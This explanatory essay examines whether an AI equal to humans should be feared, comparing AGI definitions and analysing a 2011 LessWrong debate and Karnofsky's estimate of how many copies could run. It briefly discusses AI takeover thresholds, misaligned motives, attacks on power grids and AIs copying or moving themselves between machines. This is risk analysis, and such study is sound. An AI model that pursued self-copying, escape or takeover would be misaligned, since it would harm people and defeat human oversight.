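# Whether an Artificial General Intelligence Equal to Humans Should Be Feared

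## What it means for an AI to equal humans

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as a human. "General" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess programs, which beat every living player but can only play chess. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build AGI in the coming decade.

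Some people argue that an AI equal to humans should be feared no more than another person. It would do each task about as well and as fast as people with their tools already do, so it would have no special advantage over them. Others reply that an AI is software, which its owners can copy, speed up and coordinate, so a system equal to people at every task might still be far more powerful than any person.

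People disagree about whether to fear human-level AI partly because they disagree about facts and forecasts, but much of the dispute arises because they often mean different things by "equal". One person pictures a system as capable as a single competent office worker, while another pictures a million copies of a system with a professor's grasp of every subject. Both call this human-level AI, and they might disagree less if they each described the system they had in mind.

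### Five settings

Anyone who says that an AI equals humans has to fix at least five things, and most speakers fix only one or two.

Whether an AI equals humans depends on which humans it is compared with. The median adult cannot read a chest X-ray, but a radiologist can, and a leading radiologist catches things that colleagues miss. An AI that matched the median adult at this task would be useless in a hospital, while one that matched the leading radiologist would be remarkable, yet each could be said to equal a human. An AI that matched the best person in every field would have no human equal, because nobody is a top radiologist, a top tax lawyer and a top chemist at once.

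Whether an AI equals humans depends just as much on how many tasks it must match them on. Suppose humans score 100 on each of ten tasks, and a system scores 150 on eight of them and 20 on the other two. The system averages 124, so it beats humans on average and on most tasks. But it does not beat them on every task, and it cannot do a job that needs all ten.

Comparisons of AI with humans often leave out speed. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to measure speed alongside ability rather than as part of it, and they point out that a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, gave Musser an example in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Goertzel found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did only what he could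 do on his own, but faster. Astra is therefore at most his equal in ability, though it gets more done in a day.

Cost can also change the answer, but there is more than one way to price human performance. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar puzzle games, paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives a second price of about 0.067 cents per game, which counts only the energy a tester's brain uses, valued as electricity. Astra's runs over a whole set of games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the configuration. The two human prices differ by a factor of roughly 19,000, so whether Astra is expensive compared with a human depends heavily on which one is used.

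Many copies of the same trained AI model can run at once. People who speak of "an AI" easily switch between meaning one copy, which they might compare with one person, and all the copies together, which they would have to compare with a company or a profession.

### What the main definitions fix

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning one that performs at the median human's level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things, because current models already are.

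Superintelligence (the "ASI" of their title) is a much higher bar. It has to beat a large group of experts on virtually all tasks, which Genewein and colleagues define as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system should also finish perhaps ten or more times faster. They fix the technology at 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so the human bar would otherwise rise as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem.

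This leaves a wide gap between the two definitions. A system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, but doesn't exceed them, falls into this gap. Genewein and colleagues grant that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but many people would still describe it as an AI that equals humans.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a finer scale, the "Levels of AGI", in *Position*. An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one the 90th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the next two levels as reaching the 99th percentile and outperforming everyone. To be rated as a general system, an AI must reach the relevant percentile on most cognitive tasks,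 and poor performance on physical tasks does not count against it. The comparison group for each task includes only people with the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults rather than the whole population.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that economic value can be measured, but they object that some tasks requiring intelligence have no clear price, and that law or custom could keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. They also judge that OpenAI's threshold best matches the 99th-percentile level of their scale. Someone at Google DeepMind who says "AGI" may therefore mean a system at the 50th percentile, while someone at OpenAI may mean one at the 99th.

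Even "median" is ambiguous, because it depends on which people are counted. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The median member of that sample probably cannot program, unlike the median skilled programmer, who does it for a living. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "Competent" level, which refers to skilled adults, but elsewhere they place it at the median performance of today's humans, who are a different group.

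ARC Prize focuses instead on learning. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

| Definition | Which human | How many tasks | Speed | Cost | One copy or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Median human | Most cognitive tasks | Open | Open | One system against one person |
| Superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all | Perhaps 10 times faster or more | Open | Millions of copies may count as one system |
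| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Open | Open | Open |
| Above the median, Burnell and colleagues | Median adult with upper secondary schooling | All ten mental faculties in their list | Measured separately | Open | The whole system, with its built-in tools |
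| AGI, ARC Prize | "A human" | Any skill a human can acquire | Efficiency of learning | Reported, but not part of the definition | Open |

People who fear an AI that equals humans are mostly thinking of its copies, but as the last column shows, the definitions of AGI barely mention copies. Only the definition of superintelligence covers them explicitly. Two people can therefore accept the same definition of AGI while one means a single artificial worker and the other means a workforce.

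### Whether "human-level" has a reference point

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison", not a definition. His first reason is that there is no single human standard to compare with, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to test or how to combine the results. He also argues that humans are not general in any formal sense. They fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine, and they do well at conversation because they grew up surrounded by it.

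His remedy is to write down everything that the phrase leaves out. Let $\mu$ be a distribution over tasks, that is, a statement of how often each task comes up. Let $B$ be a budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tool use, and let $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ be the score of system $A$ on task $\tau$ within that budget. The average performance is then

$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

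and a stricter measure is the highest score that the system reaches or beats on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the tasks, with each task weighted by how often it comes up.

In the ten-task example above, the score depends heavily on these choices. If all ten tasks are equally common, the average is 124. The stricter measure gives 150 if the system may fall short on two tasks in ten ($\delta = 0.2$), but only 20 if it may fall short on one. If the two weak tasks instead make up 60% of the work, the average falls to 72, below the human score of 100, although the system is the same. Majumdar proves more generally that a system can qualify as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail to qualify after an arbitrarily small shift in it. He calls claims of AGI made without specifying a distribution "not false but undefined".

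Assessing danger doesn't require an absolute measure of generality. To ask whether a system outdoes people at breaking into computers or running a company, one needs to name the task, the people it is compared with and the budget. But Majumdar's argument does rule out settling how dangerous a system is by first settling whether it "is" human-level.

### Uneven ability

The choice of tasks matters even more for real systems because their abilities are so uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users getting a crisp, correct answer to one question, then a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The usual word for this, "jagged", goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

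Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gives a recent example in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to find an unsolved problem in his own field and write a paper about it. The system chose company registration fees, found the data, designed the study, and estimated that new registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, and it had taken less than an hour of his time. But it was 182 pages long, because the system had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. A person able to design that study would almost certainly have known to shorten the paper.

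Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. It is hard to say how far away "almost" is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system that exceeds humans in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left in the other 20%. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) combined scores in ten cognitive domains into one percentage, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 (both long since overtaken), but that percentage alone doesn't show which abilities are missing.

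One could define equality as reaching the human level on all tasks. That definition is coherent however uneven the system's abilities are, but by the time its weakest ability reaches the human level, most of the others will be well past it. If abilities go on growing unevenly, there may never be a moment at which an AI equals humans. It would be below them in some respects and above them in others, and then above them in nearly all. The order in which it gains abilities also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that strong knowledge of chemical engineering, acquired before strong ethical reasoning, may be a dangerous combination. A system could have that combination without meeting any definition in the table.

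### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026 two executives said that AGI had arrived. At the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that the company made no official declaration, but Brockman said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then stated that "AGI has arrived". Both men led companies that stood to gain if customers and investors believed them, which does not disprove their claims but is a reason to ask what they had measured.

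The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold of evidence in either statement, and added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It also identified confusion about which system was under discussion. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but it came from an internal model stronger than Astra. The combined abilities of several systems are not evidence of what Astra can do.

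After Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 games in one of two test set-ups, ARC Prize said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Its caution looks sensible in hindsight, because a near-perfect score no longer sets Astra apart. By mid-November, according to ARC Prize's results table, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%.

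The claims have since grown. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk declared in a post that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that he named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

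Musk was reasoning from the best result in one field, and LeCun from driving, an ordinary skill that involves the physical world. Genewein and colleagues use a definition of superintelligence that covers virtually all domains of human activity. Under that definition, LeCun's example counts directly against Musk's claim, and a single proof, however great, could not establish it. Driving would be a weaker objection to a claim of AGI, because most definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. How much of the work the machine did also matters. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is an enthusiastic account of that month's results, but it still describes human researchers setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies.

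Researchers can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they define it differently. Some hold that it arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but already had the generality that the "G" stands for. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, disagreed, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn better.

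### Capability, motive and staying at the human level

All of these definitions concern what an AI can do, not what it would want to do. Burnell and colleagues explicitly exclude a system's "propensities", such as its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values, from their ten faculties. People can also have the same skill but different intentions, as a locksmith and a burglar do.

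The danger of an AI that equals humans depends on the answers to three questions, and people often treat evidence about one as if it settled another. The first is what such a system could do, given its speed, its cost and the number of its copies. The second is what motives it would have, and in particular whether it would be misaligned, meaning that its aims would conflict with those of the people it should serve. The third is whether it would stay at the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AIs and not only single ones.

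The argument that an AI equal to people at each task has no special advantage over them is about capability. Even if it is right, we still would not know what the system would try to do or how long it would remain equal to people.

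## The argument from equal task performance

A detailed version of the task-performance argument appeared on 22 November 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) listed objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself and transform civilisation, and answered each in a line or two. The first objection was that AGI wouldn't be a big deal, because Earth already had six billion general intelligences. As an example, lukeprog quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who saw no reason to single out AI when "we already have billions of humans".

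The commenter Logos01 thought the objection was wrong, arguing that AGI would make six trillion general intelligences possible. That would be a thousand unpaid workers for every person alive, which would matter a great deal even if each worker was only roughly equal to a human. Another commenter, faul_sname, doubted that anyone could pay for the electricity, but added that even a single human-equivalent AI "almost certainly would" far exceed people in certain domains. Logos01 denied this and built up the task-performance argument over several comments to support the denial, without ever claiming that AGI would be unimportant.

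### Four steps

With the repetitions removed, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human-equivalent AGI is, by definition, not especially likely to beat a human at any given function.
2. Where computers seem to offer an edge, as in arithmetic, recall and text entry, people already have tools that work in real time or close to it.
3. An AI does not gain the use of other software merely by being software itself.
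4. Early systems may be slow, and may match the least able humans rather than the most able.

Therefore a human-equivalent AGI has no task at which it is superior to people with their tools.

Logos01 called the claim about definition "nearly tautological", because a system better than a human at some function wouldn't be equivalent to a human at that function.

A machine that could put its thoughts directly onto a page would not write much faster than a person with existing tools. Logos01 pointed out that programs already turned speech into text and that shorthand typists could keep up with several conversations at once. Putting a thought into words takes about as long as saying it, so skipping the speech would save little time.

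Logos01 also rejected what he called a "deep myth", that an AGI would automatically have connections to databases and other programs. He pointed out that a word processor runs on a computer but can't beat a video game. His other example was the chess program Fritz, which also ran on a computer but, by his account, could be fuzzy, forget things and make mistakes. (He took Fritz for the heir of IBM's Deep Blue. It was a separate commercial product, but this error doesn't affect his argument.) He granted that builders could certainly connect an AGI to other programs, but saw no guarantee that they would, or that the AGI would use those programs any better than a person does.

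An early system could be called "human-equivalent" whether its ability matched that of Karl Childers, the intellectually disabled man in the film *Sling Blade*, or that of Sherlock Holmes. Logos01 counted brain emulations, which simulate a human brain neuron by neuron on a computer, as a form of AGI, and simulated neurons at the time ran far slower than real ones.

### From "no advantage" to "nothing to fear"

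Neither commenter concluded that a human-equivalent AI would be nothing to fear, and the four steps don't imply it. That conclusion also requires assuming that a single person is no threat to humanity and that the system counts as a single person. Both assumptions are easy to leave unstated because "an AI equal to a human" sounds like one more human.

Neither premise is about task performance, so someone can accept every step about tasks and still expect AGI to transform the world. Whether one person can threaten humanity depends on how much harm individuals have done and how much help they needed. Whether the system counts as one person depends on how many copies its owners run and how fast they run them. Logos01 had rejected the second premise before making the argument. lukeprog rejected it too, answering Deutsch that speed, copying and coordination would be transformative by themselves.

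The conclusion about tasks would still matter if it were true. As Grace (2022) outlines it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival begins with what would follow if people built superhuman systems. A system that was not better than humans at any task would fall outside that argument, at least until it improved or its owners copied it.

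### What "equal" has to mean

faul_sname replied that Logos01's first step was nowhere near tautological, unless "human-level AGI" meant an AI with roughly human ability in all domains. In that case the term would cover humans, possibly brain emulations, and a "tiny, tiny fraction" of other possible AGIs. Any other AI that people might call human-level would be better than humans at some things and worse at others.

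Suppose a person scores 100 at every skill. An AI could "equal" that person by scoring close to 100 at every skill, at least 100 at every skill, or 100 on average. Logos01's first step is true only if the AI scores close to 100 at everything. An AI that merely has to score at least 100 could score 500 at half of its skills, and one that has to average 100 could score 190 at half and 10 at the rest.

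Researchers do not usually have the strict reading in mind. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies how AI might develop, noted that a machine at least as good as a human at each mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them. The term "human-level" is partly to blame for the confusion because, as AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* explains, it wrongly suggests a machine that competes with people on equal terms. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 used an even stronger definition, asking about machines that could do every task unaided and "better and more cheaply than human workers". Under that definition, Logos01's first step is false by definition.

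One could instead call an AI human-level when it can compete with a human overall, even if it has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. AI Impacts found this definition hard to make useful. A company might pay more for a microscope than for a worker, which would make the microscope superhuman by this definition. Equal market value is weak evidence of the traits that make people nervous, such as agency or the tendency to shape the future.

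Requiring AGI to match only the median human doesn't make the first step hold either, since Genewein and colleagues, who use that standard, still expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Their forecast would be wrong only if developers added the abilities that current models lack and the models somehow lost the advantages they already have.

There is also a gap in the logic, even if one accepts Logos01's wording. Suppose an AI has only a 10% chance of being far better than people at any particular skill. It is then unlikely to be far better at whichever skill one cares to name. But if there are ten skills and the chances are independent, the probability that it is far better at one or more of them is

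$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

and with fifty skills it is above 99%. Real skills overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but "unlikely to be better at any given task" never implies "unlikely to be better at some task". The two commenters were partly talking past each other here. faul_sname claimed superiority at some skills, and Logos01 answered that there was no reason to expect superiority at most of them. Both claims can be true.

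### The weakest skill comes last

An AI's abilities change over time, which makes an exact match even harder to find. For example, a person might score 100 at each of ten skills, while an AI starts with scores of 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10 and gains 10 points a year in every skill.

| Years passed | Strongest skill | Weakest skill | Average | Skills at 100 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 55 | 1 |
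| 2 | 120 | 30 | 75 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 145 | 55 | 100 | 5 |
| 9 | 190 | 100 | 145 | 10 |

The system never scores 100, the human level, on all ten skills at once. Its average reaches 100 after four and a half years, when it is better than people at five skills and worse at the other five. After nine years it matches people at its weakest skill, so it counts as human-level in the sense of being at least as good as people at everything. By then it scores between 110 and 190 on the other nine skills.

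The example assumes that scores keep rising at the same rate past 100, but if a system learns a skill by imitating people, its progress could slow once it has little left to imitate. If no score could rise above 110, the system would end up with nine skills at 110 and one at 100, which is close to the even match that Logos01 described. Developers also tend to work on their systems' weaknesses, which would narrow the spread. But computers passed people at arithmetic and chess long ago and are now far better, so a system that included those skills would already have a wide spread. The scores also don't measure power, so a score of 190 at translation may be less worrying than 101 at finding flaws in software.

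A particular job may need only some of the ten skills. Suppose it needs the three at which the system started out best. The system is at or above the human level at all three after two years, so a person who waited for "human-level AI" at all ten skills before worrying about that job would be seven years late.

*When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the term "human level" mainly because other thresholds matter more: whether an AI can speed up AI research, take over, develop its own goals, or transform the economy, and whether it deserves moral consideration. A system may cross one of these thresholds while still failing at something people find easy. Such a failure is reassuring only if the missing ability is relevant to the threat. For example, an AI might lack emotion or a deep understanding of meaning, but neither has proved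 necessary for winning at the computer game StarCraft.

The same unevenness can also be reassuring. In the discussion of *The shape of AGI*, another LessWrong post, one participant reasons that in jobs requiring many skills, AIs will for a long time do worse than people at some of them, even while beating the human average at others. If a harmful plan requires all of its skills to succeed, weakness in one may ruin it. A plan that needs three skills is therefore more dangerous than one that needs ten, and the term "human-level" doesn't distinguish between them.

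### People and their tools

Logos01's second step compares the AI with people who have tools, which is fairer than comparing it with people who have none. faul_sname gave good support for this comparison elsewhere in the comments on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, noting that someone with a dictionary does far better on a vocabulary test and someone with mathematical software does far better on a maths test. But faul_sname drew a different lesson from such cases, arguing that a notebook greatly improves a person's memory because human memory is poor, and that an AI with as much computing power as a brain would probably be much better at whatever people are "phenomenally bad at".

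Logos01 disagreed, arguing that an AI with human abilities might need to reproduce all the computation that goes on in a human, and might then be no better than a human at using a calculator. That is possible, but the AI and the person would then have the same tools, so the tools would favor neither and wouldn't reduce any other advantage the AI had.

A tool also replaces a skill only if its user knows when to use it. A doctor who can look up any drug interaction is as safe as one who remembers them all, provided that the first doctor suspects an interaction. Lookups also take time. A thirty-second lookup feels almost instant when one needs a single fact, but a task that requires a thousand of them needs more than eight hours for the lookups alone. faul_sname made a similar point about delay, noting that a pocket calculator and a service that answers posted questions in four to six weeks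 may give the same results but are not equally useful. Access to a tool is therefore a matter of degree, which the claim that "people have tools for that" overlooks.

People also have no comparable tool for some abilities. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and nobody can read that fast, even with tools. A person can have a language model summarise the books, but then the tool that restores equality is itself an AI. If "people with their tools" may include the AI they are being compared with, people can never fall behind it, and the argument becomes trivial. The argument would also do little to reassure those who fear AI, because a person has a tool's abilities only while the tool does what the person asks.

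The comparison also changes over time as people get better tools. lessdazed, another commenter under lukeprog's post, pointed out that humans can improve their connections to computers too, though probably more awkwardly than an AGI could. Genewein and colleagues agree that people would benefit from faster computers, but they expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately. That seems likely for any advance whose results people have to read before they can use them.

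Language models have since provided a rough test of the claim about software, and the result largely supports Logos01's logic. Early language models ran on chips that performed vast numbers of exact multiplications every second, but being software did not make the models good at arithmetic, and they still got long multiplications wrong. Developers then let the models run code, query search engines and call calculators, and a model can exchange text with these programs without a keyboard or a screen. Nothing guaranteed this connection, as Logos01 had said, but developers made it because it was useful.

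Logos01's argument is most convincing for brain emulations. An emulated brain would presumably be no better at long multiplication or databases than the original person. faul_sname was content to count emulations as humans and leave them out of the dispute. This case has mattered least so far, because the systems that executives now describe as AGI are not emulations.

### How much a faster interface is worth

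faul_sname thought the human way of using a computer was "horribly inefficient". A person who wants to run a calculation has to turn the idea into a programming language, and then into finger movements. The computer shows the result as a pattern of pixels, which the person's visual system has to turn back into shapes and then into meaning. An AI might skip most of this. Logos01 replied that such a direct connection wasn't especially likely, that the AI's output would need translating for other programs anyway, and that speech-to-text programs and shorthand typists already kept up with speech.

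How much the interface matters depends on how much of the work it takes up. Suppose a task involves $T$ hours of thinking and $I$ hours of typing and reading. If a system thinks $k$ times as fast as a person and handles input and output $m$ times as fast, it finishes the task faster than a person by a factor of

$$S = \frac{T + I}{T/k + I/m}$$

Suppose an eight-hour task involves six hours of thinking and two of typing and reading. A system that thinks at human speed but has an interface that takes no time would finish in six hours. It would be 1.33 times as fast as the person, which would be useful to an employer but no reason for fear. Logos01 was roughly right about this kind of system.

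If the system thinks ten times as fast but keeps the human interface, the thinking takes 36 minutes and the typing and reading still take two hours, so the system is about 3.1 times as fast as the person. Faster thinking alone could never make it more than four times as fast, because the two hours would remain. If the interface is also ten times as fast, the task takes 48 minutes, a tenth of the human time. With a perfect interface, it takes 36 minutes, and the system is more than 13 times as fast.

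A better interface therefore helps a fast thinker much more than a slow one. Replacing human typing and reading with a perfect interface makes the human-speed thinker a third faster, but makes the fast thinker more than four times as fast. People find their keyboards and screens tolerable because they think at human speed. How much an AI equal to people in skill would gain from a better interface depends on whether it would also think faster than they do, which the definition of equality usually doesn't specify.

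If the system thinks at a tenth of human speed, as the early emulations Logos01 expected might have, its thinking takes 60 hours, and a perfect interface saves two hours out of 62. Logos01's doubts about interfaces and about early speed are therefore connected, and both were reasonable for someone picturing a machine laboriously simulating neurons.

Many tasks also involve waiting. If the example includes a two-hour laboratory test that nobody can speed up, the person needs ten hours in all. The system with ten times the thinking speed and a perfect interface needs 2.6 hours, so it is now less than four times as fast. An AI's speed advantage would be largest in work that is almost entirely thinking and text, such as programming, and much smaller wherever it had to wait for people or physical processes.

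A fast interface could even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that humans understand the world as well as they do partly because they communicate so slowly. People can process far more than they can say, so they have to form deep models of the world and of each other to convey much in few words. A machine that can send and receive everything might never need such models, or might form quite different ones. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems at least some human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it gives them enough. If Lawrence is right, a fast interface would make an AI's abilities less even, with great throughput and perhaps a weaker grasp of the ideas that people find natural, and would not bring it any closer to equaling a person at each task.

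### When a few skills are enough

faul_sname's boldest reply was that an AI wouldn't need to be better than people at much. A large superiority in a few minor skills could lead to "drastically different results". The candidates on faul_sname's list were self-improvement, energy production, computing power and finance, because an AI that excelled at any of these could use it, directly or indirectly, to become more capable still. Logos01 answered that the claims about energy and finance made no sense, and that there was no guarantee an AGI could examine its own code and improve on the work of the people who wrote it.

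The list is weak evidence because faul_sname never explained how an AI would come to excel at these things. Being better than people at one skill isn't generally enough to make a system dangerous. As lukeprog said in answer to a different objection, calculators are better than people at processing symbols "but have no power to rule the world". Arithmetic is useful, but a person needs many other abilities to get anything done with it, and a calculator has none of them. The systems worth worrying about are those with enough general ability to use their exceptional skills.

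According to *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, the first chess programs to beat the best players probably had worse intuition about the game than those players did. They won because they could search through far more possible moves, which made up for their weaker judgement. Testing each skill separately would have shown that the programs were inferior at several things grandmasters consider essential. The same could happen outside games. For instance, an AI doing research with poor taste in ideas might make up for it by trying every promising idea at once.

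But the post's other example, from the board game Go, is more encouraging. Programs that could beat the best human players turned out to have glaring weaknesses, and intermediate players who knew how to exploit them could win. An opponent with uneven abilities may be easy to defeat once someone has found its weakness. In Go, people could play as many games as they liked until they found it, and losing did them no harm. However, someone defending a power grid against an AI that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers may not get many attempts.

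It is also hard to predict which skills will matter. faul_sname counted natural language processing among the skills that would be impressive but "not particularly dangerous". Within about a decade, companies were building their most general AI systems through natural language processing.

### What is left of the argument

A narrow version of the argument holds despite these objections. If one copy of an AI runs at human speed, has the same tools as a particular person, and performs about as well as that person on every task that some harmful act requires, then it can do no more of that harm than the person could in the same position. Its other abilities don't matter. Skill at poetry, for example, doesn't affect whether it can sabotage a laboratory. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* concedes a similar point about research, that an AI that was "truly only human-level" would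 speed up progress no more than one additional human. It is hard to find a system that meets the condition, because each relevant task has to be checked, and calling a system "AGI" doesn't show how well it performs on those tasks.

Logos01's demand for reasons is also still reasonable. Running on a computer doesn't by itself make an AI better than people at a task, and anyone who claims an AI would be better should say which skill gives it the advantage and how large that advantage is. In 2011 faul_sname could only cite calculators, chess programs and the slowness of typing. Researchers can now test actual AI systems against people on the task in question, and such results would have settled many of the points on which the two commenters repeated themselves.

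The argument fails as a forecast because it gives no good reason to expect that the first AI to equal humans will not surpass them at any task. Even an AI that was no better than humans at any task could exist in large numbers. Logos01 held both that each artificial worker would be no better than a person and that there might be a thousand of them for every person on Earth.

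## Many copies and faster running

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing group, although each may be unremarkable. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, much as people think better than chimpanzees. A system that thinks only as well as a person could become either of the first two, given enough computers.

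Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. The table gives an example of how each might help a system that otherwise only equals a person.

| Advantage | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in and producing information at ever higher rates | It reads a company's files in the time a new employee needs to find them |
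| Processing speed | Faster steps of thought, or more steps in parallel | It does a week's analysis in an afternoon |
| Memory | A much larger working memory, and memorisation on the scale of the internet | It keeps every detail of a large project in mind at once |
| Moving between machines | Transferring to another computer, perhaps while running | It survives the failure of its hardware and benefits from each upgrade |
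| Lossless copying | Duplicating the program and everything it has learned | One trained accountant becomes ten thousand |
| Sharing of experience | Storing, replaying and pooling what each copy has encountered | One copy's mistake teaches all the others |

A strict equal would have to lack some of these advantages, such as vastly larger memory. But even a system that matched a person exactly, including in speed and forgetfulness, could be copied ten thousand times. A country that wants ten thousand more surgeons has to train each of them for a decade or more, while the owner of one trained AI needs only enough computers to run the copies. Sharing experience may work less well than copying. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's decisions does not always contain enough information to learn to make good ones.

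### Karnofsky's calculation

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, quantified the argument from copying in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He supposed that an AI able to do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer would arrive around 2036. He adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation such a system would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Training the system would take $10^{30}$ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy would take $10^{14}$ operations per second.

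If $C$ is the training compute and $r$ is the running compute per second of one copy, the computation that went into training could instead run the system for

$$\text{copy-years} = \frac{C}{r \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}}$$

where $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ is the number of seconds in a year. With Karnofsky's figures, $C/r$ is $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever had trained the first such system could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

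The formula gives an amount of work, and the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. Computers that needed a year to perform $10^{30}$ operations could run about 300 million copies. Faster computers that needed only 100 days could run over a billion. The copies would also work nights and weekends. A full-time employee works about a quarter of the hours in a year, so 300 million copies running for a year would work more hours than a billion full-time employees.

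Nobody knows the right values of $C$ and $r$, and the result is very sensitive to them.

| Running compute per copy (operations per second) | Copy-years if training took $10^{28}$ operations | Copy-years if training took $10^{30}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | 3.2 million | 320 million |
| $10^{15}$ | 320,000 | 32 million |
| $10^{16}$ | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| $10^{17}$ | 3,200 | 320,000 |

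Karnofsky's own case is at the top right. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computation, the computation used for the same training run could run about 300,000 copies for a year, a workforce the size of a large company's rather than a continent's. If the training run were also smaller, the total would fall to the size of a research institute's staff. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, which favours his conclusion. But he also assumed a fairly small amount of computation for training, and he notes that her central figures for both would have given more copies.

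I would not put much weight on any one cell of the table, but the reason for expecting many copies doesn't depend on a particular cell. Training a modern AI system takes enormously more computation than running it for a day, so a company that has just trained one must have the computers to run a great many copies. Someone who expects only a handful has to explain why running the system would take so much computation, or why training it took so little.

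### Counting the workers that exist

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tried a similar count for a real system. It asked how many human workers OpenAI's computers could match by running GPT-5, counting only tasks the model could already do.

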